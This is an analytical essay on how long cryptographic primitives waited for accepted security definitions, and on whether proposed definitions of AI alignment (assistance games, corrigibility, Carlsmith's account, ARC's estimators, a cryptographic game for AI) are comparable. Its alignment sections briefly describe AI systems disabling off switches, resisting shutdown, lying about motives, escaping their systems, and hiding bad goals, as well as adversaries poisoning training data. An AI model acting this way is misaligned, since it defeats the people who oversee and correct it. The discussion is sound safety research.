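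Committing encryption protects against dishonest users. Both basic games use a single random key that the adversary never learns, so they don't rule out a ciphertext that is valid under two different keys. A malicious sender could use one to show the recipient an abusive picture while a moderator, who has a different key, sees a harmless one. A committing scheme makes it infeasible to find two different keys that produce the same ciphertext, whatever the nonces, headers and messages. Stricter versions also make it infeasible to find two different headers or messages that do so. Standards bodies have now taken up these stronger goals. In 2024 NIST held a workshop on an "accordion" mode, a cipher for messages of varying length that could serve as a basis for schemes with such properties.

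The basic definition is still accepted despite these additions. Misuse resistance keeps both games and relaxes one restriction on the adversary, and commitment is a separate property that designers can also require. Designers can adopt either without giving up the original guarantee, unlike with the rival models of key exchange. The basic goal has also become the default in practice. NIST standardized two schemes for it, including one used in Wi-Fi networks, and the competition drew 57 entries. Rogaway notes that TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption with associated data.

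That last fact is a reason to date the accepted definition to 2002. However, 2000 is the better date, because the 2002 version reduces to ordinary authenticated encryption when the header is empty, and the requirements of privacy and unforgeable ciphertexts were already in place. The gaps, in years, are:

| Start event | To the 2000 definitions | To the 2002 definition with associated data |
|---|---|---|
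| Earliest likely proposal, 1977 | 23 | 25 |
| Latest likely proposal, 1988 | 12 | 14 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | 11 | 13 |

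## The six gaps compared

Authenticated encryption was the last of the six primitives to get a definition, in 2000. The table gives the best-supported dates for all six, with the gaps in years.

| Primitive | First proposal | First deployment | First definition | Accepted definition | Proposal to first definition | Proposal to accepted definition | Deployment to accepted definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
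| Public-key encryption | 1976 | about 1980 | 1982 | 1982 | 6 | 6 | about 2 |
| Digital signatures | 1976 | about 1980 | 1983 | 1984 | 7 | 8 | about 4 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | about 1990 | 1985 | 1985 | 0 | 0 | about −5 |
| Key exchange | 1976 | about 1980 | 1993 | 1993 | 17 | 17 | about 13 |
| Secure multiparty computation | 1979 | 2008 | 1982 | 1991 | 3 | 12 | −17 |
| Authenticated encryption | 1977–1988 | 1989 | 2000 | 2000 | 12–23 | 12–23 | 11 |
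| **Median** | | | | | **6.5** | **10** | **about 3** |

### Years or decades

The median wait was six or seven years for a first definition and ten for an accepted one. The median of six values is the midpoint between the third and fourth. The wide range for authenticated encryption doesn't affect the median, because even its shortest possible gap, 12 years, is in the upper half.

Most of the difference between the two medians comes from multiparty computation. Yao stated a privacy condition three years after mental poker, but the definition that compares a protocol with a trusted party came nine years after that. If Yao's condition is too narrow to count as a definition, the first definition dates from 1990, and the median wait for a first definition rises from 6.5 years to 9.

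A first definition typically took years, and an accepted one took about a decade. A wait of decades fits only individual cases. Authenticated encryption may have taken 23 years, and key exchange has taken at least 50 if acceptance requires a single standard definition. Counting key exchange that way leaves the median at 10 years but raises the mean from about 9–11 years to at least 15. The median is the safer summary when a case may still be unfinished.

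The median gap from deployment to definition is about three years, but the cases vary too much for the median to describe any of them well. People used key exchange for about 13 years before it had a definition. Multiparty computation had a definition 17 years before the Danish sugar beet auction, which *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009) describes as its first large-scale practical application.

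Several of these dates are open to dispute. Dating the definition of encryption to 1991, when it first covered adversaries who can decrypt throughout an attack, raises the median time from proposal to acceptance from 10 years to between 12 and 13.5. Dating the proposal of multiparty computation to Yao's general problem of 1982 lowers the median to 8.5 years. No other single change moves it further in either direction. Using the shortest defensible gap for all six primitives also gives a median of 8.5 years, and using the longest gives 18.

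The median from deployment is less stable because changing a single date can change its sign. If public-key encryption was first deployed in Lotus Notes in 1989 rather than in Racal-Milgo's device, the median falls from 3 years to −0.5. Using the 1991 definition of encryption instead raises it from 3 to 7.5.

Sources can give different dates for even a famous event. *Psst—It's The Definition*, an essay on Goldwasser and Micali's Turing Award, refers to their "famous 1981 paper" and notes that a magazine article dates the same achievement to 1983. The paper appeared in 1982, and the simpler two-message test followed in 1984. A two-year error is a third of the gap for encryption, though it hardly matters for key exchange.

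### Four explanations

Before 1982 nobody had a method for writing definitions of this kind, so older goals had to wait for the method too. Splitting each gap at 1982 gives the most that this could explain:

| Primitive | Years waited before 1982 | Years waited from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 6 | 0 |
| Digital signatures | 6 | 2 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 0 | 0 |
| Key exchange | 6 | 11 |
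| Secure multiparty computation | 3 | 9 |
| Authenticated encryption | 0–5 | 12–18 |

About two fifths of the total waiting was before 1982. Counting only the years after that, the median wait is 5.5 years instead of 10. Multiparty computation arguably also needed simulators, which arrived in 1985, so a lack of method might explain three more years of its wait. For encryption, though, this explanation is nearly circular, because Goldwasser and Micali developed the method in order to define encryption.

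Another possibility is that some goals are harder to define. Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) compares several definitions by complexity. The simplest is that of a one-way function, which concerns a single computational task. The definition of encryption is fairly complex by comparison. Zero knowledge is more complex, involving two parties whose requirements seem to conflict, as well as a simulator and a distinguisher. Multiparty computation is more complex still. Rogaway likewise finds models of key distribution more complex than those for pseudorandom generators or authenticated encryption.

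This fits four of the waits after 1982 but not the other two. Encryption and signatures took two years or less, while multiparty computation and key exchange took about a decade. Zero knowledge is a complex idea with a gap of zero, though its inventors were partly free to choose a goal they could define. Authenticated encryption is a clearer exception. It had the longest wait of all, yet its definition needed only two short games, and very similar games existed by 1984.

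Complexity is a better predictor of trouble after the first definition. Rogaway suggests that early attempts at complex definitions will usually contain poor choices, unexpected consequences or bugs. Key exchange now has at least twenty models, and the definitions of multiparty computation needed substantial repairs, but the two games that define authenticated encryption have hardly changed.

Some needs also went unnoticed by the people who could have written a definition. Kerberos was created at MIT, but no MIT cryptographer helped to create it. Rogaway had just finished studying there under Micali, yet he first heard of Kerberos at IBM. He and Bellare read everything they could find about it, including a four-act play explaining the design. In the play, a system developer called Athena keeps proposing a protocol and Euripides keeps breaking it, until he runs out of complaints and the protocol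 is finished. Cryptographers had worked this way before 1982, and Rogaway was dismayed to find people still celebrating it.

Rogaway also discovered what he calls a "shadow" community of researchers who analyzed such protocols, mostly with logic or algebra, and treated encryption as a sealed box. Few of them went to the main cryptography conferences, and most didn't call themselves cryptographers. The need for secure key exchange was therefore obvious to many people, but not to the theorists. Rogaway quotes Ludwik Fleck, an early sociologist of science: "What does not fit into the system remains unseen."

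Theorists' inattention could explain the two longest waits after 1982, for key exchange and authenticated encryption, since engineers were the main users of both. It doesn't explain the wait for multiparty computation, which theorists invented and then discussed for 12 years before they had an accepted definition. The explanation is also hard to test, because the main evidence that theorists overlooked a goal is often that they didn't define it.

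The remaining explanation is that few people worked on some goals. Wigderson (2008), in *Brief History of the Foundations of Cryptography*, says the mathematical work of the 1980s was done "almost solely" by theoretical computer scientists, driven mostly by curiosity. Bellare, in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, writes that provable security, the practice of defining a goal and then proving that a scheme meets it, had until recently been "largely known only to theoreticians". A group that small can pursue only a few goals at once, and researchers who follow their curiosity may not choose the goals users need.

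But the number of researchers alone predicts very little. Key exchange had hundreds of papers and went 17 years without an accepted definition, while three people proposed and defined zero-knowledge proofs in one paper. Key exchange and authenticated encryption lacked people who both knew how to write a definition and cared about the goal, so "few people" and "nobody noticed" are largely the same explanation for these two primitives.

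Most plausibly, the missing method delayed definitions for the oldest goals, complexity delayed those for multiparty computation and to some extent key exchange, and inattention explains most of the other delays. I don't put much weight on this account, because with four explanations and only six cases, some combination was almost bound to fit.

### One community and one list of goals

The accepted definitions date from 1982, 1984, 1985, 1991, 1993 and 2000, and a small circle of people wrote most of them. Goldwasser and Micali worked on the first three. Both then helped write early general definitions of multiparty computation, Goldwasser with Levin and Micali with Rogaway. Beaver, who wrote the accepted 1991 definition, had discussed early ideas with Micali and Rogaway. Rogaway and Bellare, who had been graduate students together at MIT, defined key exchange in 1993 and helped define authenticated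 encryption in 2000. The main exception is Katz and Yung, who defined authenticated encryption independently, although Yung had worked with Naor on chosen-ciphertext attacks ten years earlier.

The three primitives that Goldwasser and Micali defined together have gaps of 0, 6 and 8 years. The other three have gaps of 12, 17 and 12–23 years. The difference could reflect the pair's ability, the excitement of a new field or the order in which people took up the problems, but six cases are too few to separate these explanations.

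The definitions also share ideas. Rogaway traces authenticated encryption back to the 1982 work on encryption and the 1984 work on signatures, and the definition of multiparty computation reuses the simulator from zero knowledge. The gaps are mostly longer for the later definitions, even though these shared ideas should have made them easier to write.

Part of the reason is that several of the goals started at about the same time, so the length of each gap mostly reflects the order in which researchers reached them. The goal they reached last has the longest gap, however easy it is to define. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper is the starting point for three of the six primitives, mental poker followed in 1979, and authenticated encryption may date from 1977. The deployment dates overlap too, since Racal-Milgo's device sets the starting date for both encryption and key exchange.

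The six gaps therefore contain less information than six independent cases would. If Goldwasser and Micali had chosen another field, several end dates would probably have moved together. Yao produced an equivalent definition of encryption at around the same time, and two groups independently defined authenticated encryption in 2000, which is some evidence that the dates wouldn't have moved far. But near-simultaneous discoveries also suggest that shared conditions in the field determined the timing, which would make the cases dependent in another way.

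### Whether the accepted definitions were good enough

All these end dates assume that an accepted definition is a good enough answer to end the wait. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have disputed the value of such answers for years. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces misleading papers. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they reported "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions are right. Both referees reviewed the second paper very unfavourably, but the journal published it and invited Koblitz and Menezes to join its editorial board.

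*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives an example involving signatures. Players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, and the winner claims the prize by producing the public key that verifies the signature. With the toy RSA key $n = 33$ and $e = 3$, Alice's signature on 2 is 29. After 2 wins, Bob looks for a key of his own under which 29 is also a valid signature on 2. The key $n = 57$ and $e = 17$ works, because $29^{17}$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 57. Bob can now claim Alice's prize. He hasn't forged a signature under Alice's key, so this doesn't count as a break under the 1984 definition.

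In 2015 a researcher found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The attack would have let someone obtain a valid certificate for any website, but the designers fixed the protocol before deploying it.

Koblitz and Menezes have a similar complaint about key exchange. A thief who steals Alice's long-term key can obviously impersonate her, but some protocols that meet Canetti and Krawczyk's definition also let the thief impersonate Bob to Alice, and so obtain secrets that she would share only with him.

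They also point out that the classic definitions of encryption and signatures cover only one user. If an attack has a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding against each user, and attacking a million users takes roughly the same effort as attacking one, the chance of compromising at least one user is about one in a thousand.

Two attacks on TLS relied on details that earlier security proofs had left out. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining tags with CBC encryption was secure, but his model omitted the padding that fills up the last block. Two years later, Canvel and three colleagues recovered plaintext by working out whether a server had rejected an altered message for bad padding or a bad tag. TLS 1.1 removed most of the timing difference that revealed the reason. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure under a new definition, assuming that attackers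 can't tell why a server rejects a message. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson showed that attackers could tell from the small timing difference that remained.

If the wait ends only when a definition covers every practical attack, it hasn't ended for any of the six primitives. All six would be censored observations, and by 2026 the median wait would be at least 48 years.

Koblitz and Menezes nevertheless describe the 1984 definition of signatures as still the standard one and Canetti and Krawczyk's definition of key exchange as "widely accepted". Cramer's *Secure Signature Schemes Based on Interactive Protocols* (1994) had already treated the 1984 definition as the strongest sense in which a signature scheme can be secure. The critics' evidence concerns whether the accepted definitions are adequate, not when people accepted them.

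Some of their examples also involve failures that no definition could have prevented. In 2009 Lindell published a security proof for the method that Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then check that they saw the same values. Lindell's proof assumed that the check covered both coordinates, but the real one covered only the first. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann changed the second coordinate to zero in transit, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with zero as their secret key. The proof was about a slightly different protocol, so the attack is no reason to doubt the definition.

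Goldreich argued in reply to the 2004 paper that critics were blaming proofs for the faults of bad definitions. If a definition only requires the key to stay secret, a scheme that sends messages unencrypted can provably meet it. He thinks the important change in the early 1980s was in what cryptographers proved. He argues that precise goals matter more in cryptography than elsewhere because an adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer didn't expect. He sees mistakes as a normal part of science and a reason to apply rigorous methods more carefully.

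This is a good defence of having definitions but a weaker defence of the ones cryptographers have. It also predates the 2013 paper, which concentrates on the fault that Goldreich had conceded. Goldreich thought it evident that the definitions of zero knowledge and multiparty computation address "all reasonable security concerns". Rogaway worried that voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes, which suggests that Goldreich was too confident.

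Rogaway's view is more useful for dating definitions. He expects new definitions to contain errors, but says that in a good one these "don't greatly diminish the value of the contribution", because its core survives later changes. Most of Koblitz and Menezes's examples fit this description. Designers can stop Bob's lottery trick by adding a requirement, without changing the forger's game. Covering many users means playing the same game with many keys, and covering the theft of Alice's key means changing which sessions count as fresh.

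Attacks that measure timing or power consumption are harder to include in a definition. Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to model them all formally, and recommend specific countermeasures instead. If they are right, the core of a definition could remain unchanged indefinitely while the definition never covers some of the attacks that matter most in practice.

Another risk is deciding what a definition's core was only after seeing what survived. The 1997 definition of shared-key encryption covered only privacy. Its core remains intact if authenticated encryption is treated as a separate primitive, but if authenticated encryption is treated as a correction, then cryptographers accepted a definition with the wrong goal and replaced it three years later.

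## When work on alignment began and what definitions it has so far

Alignment is harder to date than the six primitives because nobody yet knows which early statement of the goal will prove important. Candidates for the first proposal range from 1960 to 2016, and the most likely first deployment was in 2022.

### Four possible start dates

The earliest candidate is a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that if we can't interrupt a machine once it has started, we need to be certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might choose a plan that wins on points but leads to the loss of the country, if the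 scoring rules left out the country's interests. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

One reason to date alignment to 1960 is that a first proposal is the first open publication of a goal, and Wiener's sentence states the goal of alignment about as precisely as most later versions do. A reason against that date is that he offered no way of achieving the goal, whereas each of the six cryptographic goals was introduced with at least the outline of a scheme.

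In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) named the goal "Friendly AI" and proposed a design for achieving it. The term meant AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. Early in the document, Yudkowsky concedes, "I still have not answered the question of what constitutes Friendly behavior."

Three years later, Yudkowsky suggested an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his request but doesn't help him. An AI should therefore act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes agree. Yudkowsky called this wording poetic and the accompanying quantities ad hoc. He also thought that arguing about what Friendliness should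 contain distracted from the harder technical problem of designing a framework for an AI's goal that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. So part of the delay in defining alignment may have been deliberate.

A third candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda for the machine-learning systems of the time. It uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, or switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. It might fail to tell a lost phone from litter when nobody is there to ask, experiment with a wet mop near an electrical outlet, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls this a commonly cited taxonomy but finds gaps in the definitions. The agenda did much to make the subject practical, but it can't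 be the first proposal, since it reviews earlier work on the same goal.

The best candidate for first deployment is January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the aim was to make models act "in accordance with the user's intention". People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI used their preferences as a reward signal to train the model further. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The older GPT-3 might explain gravity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

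This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product. Earlier versions, which OpenAI had trained only on examples of good answers, were already available on the same service, and counting them could make the date about a year earlier. Axios reports that the new model was "far from fully aligned", but it still counts as a deployment, just as Racal-Milgo's device counts as a deployment of RSA although nobody had defined what RSA was supposed to achieve.

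| Start event | Years elapsed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wiener's warning, 1960 | 66 |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | 25 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | 10 |
| InstructGPT as OpenAI's default, 2022 | 4 |

For comparison with the six primitives, 2001 is the best date for the proposal because it is the earliest of the three dates by which someone had both stated the goal and tried to design for it. Applying the rule about open publication literally would give 1960 instead.

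### Assistance games

The oldest mathematical candidate still in wide use is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2016. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants, and only the person knows $\theta$. An ideal pair of strategies, $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_R$ for the machine, maximizes the expected total reward

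$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two actions, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The machine has to work out what the person wants from what the person does.

One attraction is that the machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person, who knows which case applies and will stop a bad action, is worth 6 on average, so the machine waits.

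This depends on the person being right. Suppose the machine is 95 percent sure the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Acting immediately is now worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 8.45, so the machine does better by ignoring the person.

An assistance game defines what it means for a machine to help someone, assuming the person has stable preferences that $\theta$ can represent and acts on them in a way the machine can interpret. Mainly researchers use this definition. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still far from having a model of people rich enough for this approach to prevent side effects in general. Roth teaches assistance games as one of twenty topics in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania. The others include voting theory, calibrated prediction and debate between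 AI systems.

### Corrigibility

Researchers who formalize corrigibility try to define a machine that accepts correction, without first defining what goals it should have. Their usual test case is an off switch, and the difficulty is finding a reward that gives the machine no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

Suppose a machine gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job and nothing if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. If it gets 12 for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If designers set the reward for being switched off to exactly what the machine would otherwise have received, it becomes indifferent. But it then also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any machine it designs.

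Wiener doubted that the goal was coherent. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Cryptographers once had a similar argument that provably secure signatures were impossible, and it turned out to contain a mistake. Wiener's argument is too informal for anyone to find the mistake, if there is one.

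The case for corrigibility assumes that whoever controls the off switch will use it well. Corrigibility is also only part of what people want from AI, since a machine that does nothing never resists correction. Many researchers use the idea, but mostly without a formal definition, and it appears in this informal sense in both accounts that follow.

### A definition in words

In February 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that solving the alignment problem means that people avoid losing control of AI, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely. Superintelligent AI here means AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task.

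An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in problematic ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Examples include resisting shutdown, lying about its motives and escaping the system it runs on. People have lost control if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet.

This definition covers more of what people worry about than an assistance game does, and Carlsmith is unusually clear about what it excludes. It doesn't require that people can safely build still more powerful systems, that their methods can compete with those of reckless rivals, or that control lasts. The problem could therefore count as solved shortly before a catastrophe. The definition also requires only that some people could use the benefits, so it allows for a totalitarian regime that controls superintelligent AI and uses it badly.

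But Carlsmith's definition is not a security definition in the cryptographic sense, because it includes no experiment that an AI system could pass or fail and no number that measures how close the system came. It takes the intentions of users and designers as given, and assumes that most losses of control would be obvious to anyone watching. The clearest example of later work that builds on it is Carlsmith's own *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the sixth essay in the same series.

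### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on the narrower question of how to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic. Testing is a poor way to find out, because if a network fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 99.9 percent chance of finding no failures. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, describes a plan to estimate the failure rate from the network's internal workings and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

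The method must never rely on unseen behavior resembling behavior already seen. The researcher's example asks whether numbers below $2^{30}$, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each even case scores +1, each odd case scores −1, and the goal is to estimate the average. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 600 even cases and 400 odd ones. With ordinary sampling, they would assume that the rest are similar and estimate 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from an argument that the scores should balance out and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002.

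ARC conjectures that for every type of network, there is an estimator of this kind that performs at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC already has such an estimator for a simple type of network. But the weights of trained networks are not random, and ARC calls its estimators "mechanistic" without clearly defining the word. A related hope is to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet managed to state this as a mathematical conjecture.

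Even a complete success would leave out the part Wiener worried about, a mathematical function that scores the network's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. The plan requires such a function. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and notes that people may have been struggling with it for millennia. ARC is the main user, though it gives parts of the work on estimators to academics.

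### Guarantees in advance

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI typically combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves an AI system will meet the specification in that model. Safety is then defined as meeting the specification. A proof would be only as good as the specification and the model, much as Lindell's proof for Bluetooth depended on its assumption about which coordinates the devices checked.

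The closest institutional link to cryptography is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which Goldwasser founded with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, a safety researcher who left OpenAI to do so. RESI aims to make safety a property that designers specify in advance, and lists "rigorous definitions of safety objectives" among the results it hopes to produce. It has not yet settled its working groups' topics or produced a definition, but its aims are evidence that experienced people think definitions are missing.

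RESI offers cryptography as its model but simplifies the field's history. It describes researchers formulating definitions and inventing public-key encryption, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs to satisfy them. Only zero-knowledge proofs were introduced together with their definition. The definition for public-key encryption came six years after the idea, and the one for signatures came eight years after.

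### A cryptographic game for AI

The candidate that most closely resembles a cryptographic definition is also one of the newest. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) model an AI system as a set of algorithms that gather data, learn from it over several rounds and then answer prompts. A predicate, $\varphi$, determines whether an answer is acceptable. It takes the prompt, its context and the result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless.

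The first of their two games covers normal use. The system gathers data and trains. An algorithm $B$, which has the same sources of data but not the trained model, picks a prompt and a context, and the system answers. The system is $p$-complete if, for every efficient $B$,

$$\Pr[\varphi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result}) = 1] \geq p$$

This is stricter than it sounds, because $B$ can be any efficient algorithm, including one that always submits the same question. A system that always fails on one known question therefore has $p = 0$, even if it answers almost everything else well.

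In the second game, an adversary tries to make the system give an unacceptable answer. Its powers are a list of options. It may be able to see the model, tamper with the training data, insert text into the context, or put questions to the model before choosing its prompt. Its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{the adversary wins}] - (1 - p)$$

so it gets no credit for failures that would happen anyway. If $p$ is 0.97 and an adversary can cause failures 40 percent of the time, its advantage is 0.37. The system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above some small $\varepsilon$. A system that always fails is perfectly secure by this measure, since nobody can make it fail more often, so a good system must pass both games.

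A second predicate, $\psi$, excludes trivial wins. For example, an adversary who can change the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask it whether they can. $\psi$ serves the same purpose as the freshness rule in key exchange, and rival definitions diverged on that rule. Villa and colleagues say what $\psi$ should depend on for adversaries who can change the training data, but they don't give a formula.

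### The missing judge

The larger gap is $\varphi$, which Villa and colleagues say is not implementable. They say that in general-purpose systems neither correctness nor usefulness "can be algorithmically defined". For example, if you ask an assistant about your next meeting and it says that it's the one after your current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, and it takes a person to recognize that. They also treat $\varphi$ as relative to the designer's goals, so a model that a company builds to say that elephants can fly counts as aligned when it says so.

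A definition can rely on a $\varphi$ that no computer can evaluate. The 1984 definition of semantic security covered functions that no computer could calculate, and the soundness of a proof system refers to false statements that a verifier couldn't recognize as false on its own. But those functions and statements are mathematically fixed, even when nobody can compute them. This definition leaves $\varphi$ for someone else to specify.

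The definition of secure multiparty computation also leaves one part unspecified, the function that the players should compute. The definition was still useful, because the Danish farmers could write down the rule for setting the price of sugar beet contracts. Nobody can write down $\varphi$ for a general-purpose assistant, so Villa and colleagues have defined what it means to attack an AI system's alignment without defining alignment.

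Their framework can still produce theorems. One concerns building a system from a "creative" part that proposes answers and a "boring" part that accepts or rejects them. For example, the first could be responsible for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness. If the parts are $p_1$-complete and $p_2$-complete, the combination is $p$-complete with

$$p \geq p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

because it fails only if one of the parts does. Parts that work 99 and 98 percent of the time give a system that works at least 97 percent of the time. Failures add up quickly, though, and for ten parts that each work 95 percent of the time, the same reasoning guarantees only 50 percent.

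The proof sketch also skips a case. Suppose the creative part always gives helpful but harmful answers, and the boring part correctly rejects them all. Each part meets its own standard perfectly, yet the system never answers. The theorem holds only if $\varphi$ accepts this silence. But if silence were always acceptable, a system that never answered would be perfectly complete. So $\varphi$ also has to specify when refusing is the right response, which is one of the questions people most often disagree about.

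### One goal or several

Goldwasser, who helped write cryptography's definitions, is not convinced that alignment is a suitable thing to define. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she said that Wikipedia explains alignment as "aligning with human values", and added, "I don't even know what that means". She explained that human values seem to keep changing. A definition could still take the values of a given moment as an input, but it would then have the same blank as $\varphi$.

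Cryptographers never defined "security" in general either. They defined privacy, unforgeability and other goals one at a time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed five problems in 2016, and Roth's course covers twenty topics, which suggests that alignment may also be several goals.

At least one member of the family already has an accepted definition. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of data that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure $M$ has differential privacy with parameter $t$ if, for all such pairs and every set of possible outputs $S$,

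$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{t} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

When $t$ is 0.1, adding or changing your record makes any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The US Census Bureau used this definition to protect the 2020 census, and it also applies to training neural networks. The definition appeared 16 years before InstructGPT was deployed, so the gap measured from that deployment is −16 years.

Villa and colleagues argue that this kind of privacy conflicts with usefulness. In their version, an adversary sees a trained model and guesses which of two examples was in its training data, with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose the model learns to tell cats from dogs from $n$ labeled pictures. Swap the labels one picture at a time. Each swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most $2\varepsilon$, so all $n$ swaps can change it by at most $2n\varepsilon$. But a model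 that learned from the swapped labels should call cats dogs. If it is right with probability $p$ in both cases, its chance of answering "cat" for a cat has to fall from $p$ to $1 - p$, and therefore

$$p \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + n\varepsilon$$

With 10,000 pictures and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the model is right at most 51 percent of the time. The argument is sound for the tiny advantages that cryptographers usually demand, if the learning method treats the two labels alike. But we can learn little from it about differential privacy in practice. When $t$ is 1, an adversary can guess correctly up to 73 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.23, and with three or more pictures the bound rises above 100 percent. So the definition is still viable, but designers can't simply adopt cryptography's standard for what counts as negligible.

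Other members of the family sound simple but have been hard to define. Amodei and colleagues tried to define a machine that avoids side effects. Penalizing any difference from the starting state would make the machine prevent other people from changing anything. The outcome could instead be compared with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, but if the machine is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. A measure of influence from information theory counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as only one bit of influence. These attempts resemble the first answers of Katz and Lindell's students, who were also trying to define something that everyone thought they understood.

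It seems right to treat alignment as a family of goals, but wrong to conclude that it is already partly defined in the way that matters most. Differential privacy was defined without anyone having to judge whether an output was good. Most of the remaining alignment goals, including the one Wiener described, require that judgement. Every candidate definition above takes it from somewhere else, whether the person's $\theta$, the hand on the switch, the designer's intention, a scoring function, a specification or $\varphi$.

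### Whether any candidate has been accepted

Assistance games come closest to an accepted definition of alignment. They are mathematical and researchers teach them, so 2016 is a reasonable date for a first definition, 15 years after *Creating Friendly AI*. That date is about as firm as 1982 is for the first definition of secure computation, when Yao gave a narrow privacy condition.

None of the candidates passes the tests of acceptance that the cryptographic definitions passed. Later work doesn't take any of them as its default, and Roth's course presents assistance games as one approach among many. There is no counterpart to NIST's request for semantically secure encryption, and no equivalence proof like the one that reassured Sloan. It is hard to see how one could exist, because the candidates describe different things: a cooperative strategy, a response to a switch, an outcome for humanity,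 an estimate and a game. The rival models of key exchange at least all require that an adversary be unable to recognize a fresh key.

Alignment still has no accepted definition, so its wait is a censored observation. The wait has lasted at least 25 years from the best-supported proposal date and at least four from the first deployment.

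## Whether the six gaps give a base rate for alignment

A base rate is a starting forecast that comes from how similar cases turned out. A doctor who wants to know how long a patient will take to recover can look at the last hundred patients with the same injury. Using the six primitives in this way requires an argument with four premises:

1. Defining alignment is the same kind of task as defining a cryptographic primitive.
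2. The wait for a definition of alignment has a start date.
3. The six primitives are a fair sample of such tasks.
4. Research on alignment moves at about the pace that cryptography did.

If all four are true, the time from the proposal of alignment to an accepted definition should be similar to the six gaps for cryptographic primitives. Those gaps range from 0 to 17 years, or from 0 to 23 if authenticated encryption is dated from 1977.

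### Training and adversaries

The main similarity between cryptography and alignment is that both need requirements that hold up when something searches hard for a way around them. In cryptography, an adversary does the searching. AI systems have adversaries too, such as users who try to trick a model into giving an unacceptable answer. A system that had acquired bad goals and hid them from its developers would itself be an adversary in the full sense.

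The usual objection is that training, unlike an adversary, doesn't look for ways to defeat the designers' defenses. It adjusts the numbers in a network to improve a score, and it can even produce better behavior than the designers managed to specify. Language models already trained on large amounts of text often generalize sensibly from a few examples, where a model without that training would learn a shortcut. On this view, alignment is closer to ordinary engineering, and cryptography's experience with worst-case definitions is a poor guide to it.

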